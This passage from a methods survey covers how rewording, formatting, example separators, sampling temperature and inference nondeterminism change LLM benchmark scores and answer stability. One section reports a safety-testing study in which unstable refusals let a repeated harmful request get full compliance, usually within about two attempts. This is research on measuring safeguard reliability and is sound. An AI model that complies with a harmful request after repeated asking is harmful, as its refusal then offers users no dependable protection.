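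Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured formatting failures separately from changes in the model's answer. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return the result as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Qwen2.5-7B returned valid JSON in 98.6% of responses with the original instruction, but in only 31.2% with one paraphrase. The category it chose still usually stayed the same, with agreement often above 90%. Mistral 7B returned valid JSON at least 96% of the time with all four versions of the instruction.

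A tester should score each answer separately for meaning and format. Correcting the format won't necessarily fix every error. In *PromptPort* (2026), Qwen-7B extracted details of cameras and lenses from text and scored 0.42 on its raw output. Its score rose to 0.59 when the scoring allowed for differences in format, but many errors of substance remained.

### Checking the judge

An LLM judge's verdict may also depend on how the tester words its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this by giving 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged to see how often each judge agreed with itself. Subtracting that rate from the judge's agreement across the two wordings shows the effect of rewording beyond ordinary noise.

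| Judge's task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude cases in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Such a judge's agreement is already low, so rewording can't reduce it much, and the judge can look insensitive to wording simply because it is noisy. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss of more than two points only for the first two tasks.

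Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to high or low cut the loss to 7.4 points. A judge that checks answers should therefore give a yes-or-no verdict where possible. The 5.7-point figure may be too high for the kind of checking Hua and colleagues did, because their judge could see the correct answer and the judges in JudgeSense could not.

The judge's instructions should stay the same for all variants of a question. Otherwise, a change in the judge's behaviour could look like a change in the tested model's answers. Even then, the judge's occasional errors can create false reversals. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, and a model answers 12 variants of a question correctly, there is a 22% chance that the judge will reject at least one of them. People should therefore recheck the questions on which the judge's verdicts differ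 between variants.

### When steady averages hide reversals

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy and, on most of the question sets, for rankings. The evidence is much weaker for individual answers, as their human check shows. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice sets and from GPT-4.1-mini on the others.

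| Question set | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, this happened on 48%. Average accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change. For example, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates, yet the correctness of its answer changed on 14% of the sampled questions. Gains on some questions must have roughly cancelled losses on others.

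Some of these changes may have other causes. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, so their effect is not due to wording alone. The students agreed with one another less often on NarrativeQA than on the other sets, and some apparent reversals there may be marking errors. Twelve templates also give each answer many chances to change, so the rate at which two templates disagree is a better estimate of the risk to a user who rewords a prompt once. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.81 for all six sets together and 0.67 for GPQA Diamond. These scores imply that two templates picked at random disagreed on correctness for at most about 9% of all the questions and 16% of those in GPQA Diamond.

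The rankings were not always stable either. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 with the LLM judge, but it was 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included the three commercial models. Models with very different scores keep their order when each score shifts slightly, so a high correlation may partly reflect which models the researchers chose to compare.

### Choosing a measure

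The measures are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four variants. In the table, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| Question | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share right | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
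| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 56.25% | |

The spread is the best variant's accuracy minus the worst's, here 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points. The standard deviation, here 20.7 points, measures how far the variants' accuracies typically lie from their average. Both figures show how much the choice of wording could change a published score. Choi's measure, XParaCon, is based on the standard deviation. The spread tends to grow as testers add variants, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of variants.

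The variance split asks how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the questions and how much from the variants:

Var(Y) = variance between items + average variance within items

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an item is a question. If a fraction p of the answers is right, the variance of Y is p × (1 − p). For all 16 answers, this is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The average variance within items is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.109, which is 44% of the total. The other 56% comes from differences in accuracy between questions.

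Suppose the results for question C are 0011 instead of 1100. The model is still right on half the variants of C, so the within-item share stays at 44%. But the accuracies of the four variants become 50%, 50%, 75% and 50%. The spread falls from 50 to 25 points because more of the changes in answers now cancel out across questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | C = 1100 | C = 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
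| Spread | How far apart are the best and worst wordings? | 50 points | 25 points |
| Standard deviation | How much does accuracy typically vary with the wording? | 20.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Pairwise reversal rate | How often do two wordings give different results? | 29% | 29% |
| Questions with any reversal | How many questions can at least one wording affect? | 50% | 50% |
| Questions right under every variant | How often can users rely on any of the wordings? | 25% | 25% |
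| Within-item share | How much of the variation in correctness comes from the variants? | 44% | 44% |

Reversal rates are the most direct measures of wording sensitivity, but researchers count reversals in different ways. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports failures under a single paraphrase separately from failures under at least one of five. The second count is normally higher, so a reversal rate is hard to interpret without the number of variants. If each variant independently reversed 5% of answers, five variants would affect 23% of questions and twelve would affect 46%. In practice, reversals tend to occur on the same questions, so the rise is smaller.

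The example counts only changes in correctness. A model that gives four different wrong answers to question D would still have a row of zeros. To catch such changes, a person or an LLM judge must compare the meanings of the answers with each other as well as with the correct answer.

The share of questions a model answers correctly under every variant depends heavily on its ordinary accuracy. Thomas and Thomas found that DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and gave only correct answers on 82% of theorems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86% and 50%. The gap between the models was about 10 points on the first measure and 32 on the second. If errors were independent and each theorem had six versions, accuracy alone would predict an even larger gap on the second measure, with scores of 80% and 40%.

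To separate sensitivity from ability, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one rewording made Claude Haiku 4.5 wrong on 41.9% of these and DeepSeek V3 wrong on 4.7%. This shows how securely a model holds on to its correct answers, but it leaves out wrong answers that become right. A tester who wants to know whether a variant lowers accuracy must count both. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b for answers that turn wrong and c for answers that turn right:

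χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a reworded prompt changes 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, McNemar's test statistic is (60 − 50)² / (60 + 50) = 0.91. This is well below 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so there is no clear evidence that the rewording lowers accuracy. However, it did change whether 11% of the answers were correct.

Two published indices compare pairs of prompt variants. ProSA, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the difference in score between pairs of variants of the same question. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this average equals the pairwise reversal rate in the table. POSIX, which Chatterjee and colleagues introduced the same year, measures how much the log probability of a response changes when another variant replaces the prompt, adjusted for the length of the response. POSIX can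 therefore detect a shift before any answer changes, but only if the tester can obtain token probabilities.

The within-item share can mislead when a model is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly under all four variants, and the other two correctly under only three. Only 2 of its 400 answers are wrong, but the within-item share is 75%, because the total variance is also tiny. Testers should report the within-item variance itself (0.004 here) next to the share. If they run each prompt only once, as Romanou and colleagues did, that variance may also include sampling noise.

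All these figures need a margin of error. If a model reverses its answer on 20 of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 15%. Adding questions narrows this interval more than adding variants does, because answers to variants of the same question tend to be alike. For the same reason, testers who estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling their data should draw each question with all its variants rather than draw individual answers.

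## How much rewording changes the answers of recent models

### The early findings

The largest and most often quoted figures on wording sensitivity come from models that are several years old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options. They tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The gap between the best and worst layouts reached 76 percentage points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median gap was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the maximum was 56 points and the median 6.4.

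Layout also affected which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with a different layout.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions given to models. Their main test covered 16 open models, including Flan-T5, T0, Alpaca and Vicuna, none with more than 15 billion parameters. On one task, a version of T0 ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. The same change in wording can also help one model and hurt another in the same family. In instructions to write a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

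Some of these effects probably come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer. It scored 4% when the words had no quotation marks and 70% when they did. Guessing would score about 50%, so 4% suggests that the scoring program missed correct answers or that the model often picked neither word.

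### Typos, spacing and paraphrases in newer models

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues last revised in October 2026, covers newer models and a wider range of edits. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from six multiple-choice sets on general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the six sets, in percentage points, for four of the models.

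| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Minor words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Worst of three paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
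| *Accuracy on the original prompts* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *66.4%* | *81.5%* |

The worst word-level change lowered Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while the worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. This comparison makes paraphrases look slightly less harmful, because the worst was picked from six word-level changes but only three kinds of paraphrase. On average, word-level changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by 3.2 points and paraphrases lowered it by 0.1. For GPT-5, the average drops were almost the same, at 5.5 points for word-level changes and 5.0 for paraphrases.

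The GPT-5 results are hard to interpret. Every change except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2. Because the loss depended so little on the kind of edit, something other than the edits may have caused part of it. GPT-5 also scored lower on the original questions than the far smaller Qwen3-4B, so these results are a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with more reasoning. The effect of paraphrasing also varied widely between question sets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5.

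A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. For paraphrases, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.84 to 0.89, about what two such swaps would produce. Quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

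The edits accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares include sampling noise and are upper limits on the effect of the edits. Noise affects the losses in the table less, since random gains and losses largely cancel out over thousands of questions. The shares also depend on how severe the edits are.

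Some edits lowered scores far more when the task was to write code. After word-level changes, Qwen3-32B's score on a set of programming problems fell from 37% to 1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 48% to 2%. The models often copied the damaged words into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run even if the logic was right. On school maths problems, the same kinds of edit lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.

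### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared the effects of changing a question's words and changing its grammar. They had Llama 3.3 70B write two new versions of each question, one with synonyms and one with a different sentence structure, such as passive instead of active voice. They then tested 23 models at temperature zero, ranging from a Gemma model with 0.3 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

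| Question set and measure | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice general knowledge (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA, written answers on clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The large loss on MMLU may come partly from faulty variants. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but in their own example question it changed the answer option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", and the option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A person who knew the theory might also hesitate over these options.

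All eleven models that got more than 75% of the original questions right lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, although they came from several companies and differed greatly in size. Such similar losses would be expected if the rewriting had damaged the same questions for every model. Checking this would require comparing the models' answers question by question.

Brittlebench also includes MMLU and Llama 3.3 70B. This model lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but only 0.8 points on average over Brittlebench's six sets when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary. Three annotators had rated GPT-4o's paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Kostić and colleagues also reworded the answer options and used a different mix of questions, but the quality of the rewriting probably explains some of the gap.

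Replacing words with synonyms barely changed the models' ranking on MMLU, because most of the strong models' scores fell by similar amounts. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.98. Rankings were less stable on the other two benchmarks, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

### The character between worked examples

Many prompts include worked examples to show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break.

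| Model | Best accuracy on MMLU | Worst accuracy on MMLU | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 31% | 29 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 33% | 46 points |

GPT-4o has the largest spread, but much of it comes from one separator, the question mark, which gave an accuracy of 33%. The model's average accuracy over the 30 separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark result accounts for more than half of the variance. A spread shows how bad the worst choice can be, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical choice would lower accuracy.

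The effect also depends on the questions. The spread for Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.6 points on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, but 40 points on a set of common-sense questions.

Su and colleagues also added a line to the prompt that named the separator. This raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 28 points in all three Llama and Qwen models they tried it on, which suggests that the original prompts had not made the boundaries between examples clear. The finding matters most to developers and testers who put worked examples in their prompts. It provides little evidence about how answers change when a user simply rewords a question.

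### Questions without a correct answer

Opinion questions have no answer key, so a scoring program can't mark a correct answer wrong. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five older models at temperature zero on 200 opinion questions about topics such as technology and education, along with five paraphrases of each. GPT-4o-mini helped write the questions and produced the paraphrases. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

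DeepSeek Reasoner was the most consistent, with about 91% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

High consistency can be misleading if a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

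Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 90% of questions and "No" to the rest, in both the original and reworded versions. The two sets of answers would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 88% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. In the actual test, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

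Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. One original asked whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase asked whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who favours grants for poorer students, for example, could reasonably answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second. Only one person checked the paraphrases, so the models' true consistency may be higher than these figures.

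*When Protection Overrides Consequences* covers newer models and uses stricter checks on the rewording. Four models answered 262 reworded prompts about how to act in a given situation, four times each, at their lowest reasoning setting. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in their average choices. Like average accuracy, these averages don't show how often individual choices changed.

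### Whether larger models are steadier

Rewording usually affects larger models somewhat less, but the improvement varies. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 9.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 7.5. The drop was 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. The difference was greater for padding, which lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 21.6 points and the larger one's by 10.5. None of the six open models lost more than 1.2 points from the worst paraphrase, so size could make little difference there.

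Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when synonyms replaced words in MMLU questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This does not show that larger models are more fragile, because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 26% on the original questions, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Faulty rewordings would also lower the scores of models that had answered the original questions correctly. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

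Other recent work has found similar results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on altered school maths problems. Every model did worse under some kind of change, but the stronger ones still did well when surface changes kept the meaning. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier tests with survey questions, in which larger models generally gave more consistent answers but all models remained sensitive to paraphrasing and the order of the options.

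### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning could help a model recover the intended question from a damaged prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They gave Opus 4.5 prompts damaged in three ways: typos, deleted words and extra spaces.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy on original prompts | Accuracy on edited prompts | Loss | Increase in errors |
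|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.79 points | 35% |
| With chain of thought | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.38 points | 34% |

Chain of thought made the model more accurate on both original and edited prompts, but it reduced the accuracy lost to the edits by only 0.41 points. The edits raised the number of errors by about a third with or without chain of thought. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated the written reasoning slightly lower on edited prompts, so the edits may have interfered with the reasoning that was supposed to correct for them.

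The same limit is clearer in GPT-4o, an older model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), chain of thought raised its accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in some of the words lowered it to 70%. On three other question sets, chain of thought had no consistent advantage over answering directly.

Both experiments used the prompt to ask a model to reason, which is different from turning on a built-in reasoning mode. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares models from five families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with that mode on and off. In both settings, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine when reasoning was on, but a difference of one pair could easily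 be due to chance. Ten pairs are too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm from reasoning.

Few results cover full reasoning modes, and few cover any model released in the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on rewritten tables, is an exception, but it does not write text. Anyone who plans to use a current model with extended reasoning will need to test it, because the Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 figures may not apply.

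### A flaw in the models or in the scoring

Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported sensitivity to how answers are scored. The evidence for this is strongest for the large losses that layout changes cause in small models. In Brittlebench, putting quotation marks around a prompt that included worked examples cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing would score between 20% and 25%, so many of the responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Such format failures do not show that the model chose a different answer.

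Scoring may also account for part of the loss in stronger models. The three edits in the chain-of-thought test lowered Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main results, but by only 2.79 points on average in that test. To calculate the 2.79-point average, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. They also pooled all the questions, which gave more weight to the larger sets, so the difference does not reflect scoring errors alone. The remaining loss suggests that damaged text can make even a strong model choose the wrong answer.

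Careful paraphrasing lowers average scores only slightly in most of the recent models; the main exception is GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. Individual answers are less stable than the averages. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers and still found reversals, so automated scoring cannot explain those.

The effect of rewording also depends on the type of question. In Brittlebench, the edits accounted for more than half of the variance in correctness on MMLU and GPQA. On the other four sets, most of the variance came from differences in question difficulty. Multiple-choice questions also limit how an answer can change, so they may understate the risk that rewording changes a written answer.

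*Hallucination-R1* uses a model trained to paraphrase short factual questions in ways that cause errors. When GPT-5 had first answered a question correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer about 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the question set and the version of the paraphrasing model. With five paraphrases, at least one led to a wrong answer for 12% to 26% of these questions. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the paraphrases were designed to find weaknesses. Some of the errors may also come from sampling noise, since a model can answer a question correctly by luck and then get it wrong when asked again in the same words.

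## What temperature does to answers, and how to tell its noise from a wording effect

Some of the answer reversals that testers attribute to rewording would have happened anyway, because a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. How often this happens depends partly on the temperature. A higher temperature can make individual answers much less stable while barely changing average accuracy, so testers have to measure stability and accuracy separately.

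Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. At a temperature of 1, it gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on question A and 0.4 on question B. The table shows what happens at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Chance of getting A right | Chance of getting B right | Average accuracy | Chance that two repeats disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 0% |
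| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 48% |

Greedy decoding always gets question A right and question B wrong. With sampling, the model gets each right about half the time, but the loss on A equals the gain on B, so accuracy stays at 50%. On real tests, the losses and gains won't cancel so neatly. A good model gives the right option the highest probability on most questions, so sampling should lower its accuracy somewhat.

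### Temperature and average accuracy

Researchers usually cite a now fairly old experiment on accuracy, from *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024). Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, took a multiple-choice exam of 100 questions on subjects such as science, law and medicine. They answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy did not change significantly for any model. GPT-3.5 also took a longer exam of 1,000 questions, with the same overall result (p = 0.40). At temperatures above 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the short exam dropped quickly, and by about 1.6 it wrote incoherent text and scored zero.

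Temperatures up to 1 may still have an effect. Most of the models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and Renze and Guven's Kruskal–Wallis test treats the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions. A paired test would have detected smaller differences. On two of the ten subjects in the longer exam, law-school logic puzzles and SAT maths, GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures. Renze and Guven traced this to the pattern in the table above. At temperature zero the model tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, and at higher temperatures its results were mixed, but the average stayed about the same.

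In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) found that the effect of temperature depended on the model. Grover tested three open models on 240 arithmetic problems, using greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Mixtral-8x7B stayed at about 30% accuracy and Qwen2.5-3B at about 12%, while OLMoE-7B fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Mixtral and OLMoE are both sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so sparsity alone can't explain the fall. Grover attributes it to training, because OLMoE was the only one of the three not trained to follow instructions.

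That is thin evidence, since it rests on one model and a difference of about five problems. The scoring may also have contributed to the difference. Grover's program took the first whole number in each response as the answer. This works well for Qwen, which always replied with only a number, but less well for OLMoE, which nearly always added explanations.

### Temperature and reversals

The effect on individual answers is easier to detect. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured it on refusals, using 876 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws) for each of the five. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five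 responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, the rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. An evaluator who looked only at that share could have concluded that the least stable setting was the safest. Larsen suggests that the models may simply have written less coherent text at that temperature.

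Reversals were most common on requests where it is debatable whether answering would do harm. Of the 112 requests Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This fits the margin argument, because a small change can reverse the response when a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply.

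Safety testers usually run each prompt once. To test how reliable a single run is, Larsen compared the verdicts on single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on all its responses to the same prompt, this time using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Responses used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
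| Majority of three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

With the temperatures pooled, a single run would therefore misclassify about one request in 13. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because Larsen compared each response with a majority verdict that included it. At a fixed temperature, that verdict came from only five responses.

The reversal rates are probably too high, because the judge adds noise. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. The three-way labels also count a change from refusal to partial help as a reversal. Across all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of requests had at least one change of label. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, this fell to 11.4%.

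An attacker can exploit the remaining instability by repeating the request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even with greedy decoding at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen2.5 to only 18%. The variation starts with floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real systems keep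 more digits, but they do a vast number of additions for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the varying order of addition to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Many developers assume the order varies because the cores of a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times, but the server would produce exactly the same results if it received exactly the same batch again. Users can't see or control how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can get slightly different raw scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and with it the rest of the response.

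Thinking Machines tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference is not an answer reversal. The company then replaced parts of the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. After that, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

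Routing may add more variation, because a provider can send identical requests to machines with different chips or software versions, which may round differently. Users can't observe this directly, but they can compare two companies that host the same model. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 questions about compass directions 90 times through OpenAI and 90 times through Microsoft, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The average scores were 84.0% and 83.3%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The two services also format messages differently, so the machines may not be the cause.

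The answer itself can change too, as Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found when they ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. These are GPT-4o's results on four of the sets, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Question set | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in some runs and wrong in others |
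|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Professional accounting | 5% | 67% | 31% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% |

Accuracy varied less than this, with the best and worst of the ten runs differing by at most about 15 percentage points across all the models and sets. Answers were less stable when the models wrote longer responses, which contain more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. Some of the changes may be scoring errors, because Atil and colleagues used a program with many fixed rules to extract the answers.

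In one study, Llama 3 8B gave identical results every time when the researchers ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. Blackwell and colleagues also got identical results from a small Llama 3 model on a local computer with a fixed seed. Running a model locally doesn't guarantee identical results, though. Larsen did so using standard software that processed prompts in batches, and the responses still varied.

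### Which models let a tester set the temperature

Testers can't set the temperature to zero on many current reasoning models. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The last row relies on a summary of Google's later instructions by Schmalbach, a software developer.

| Model | Can a tester set the temperature? |
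|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5 | No; developers should leave it out, and some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google strongly recommends the default of 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No; the models ignore it |

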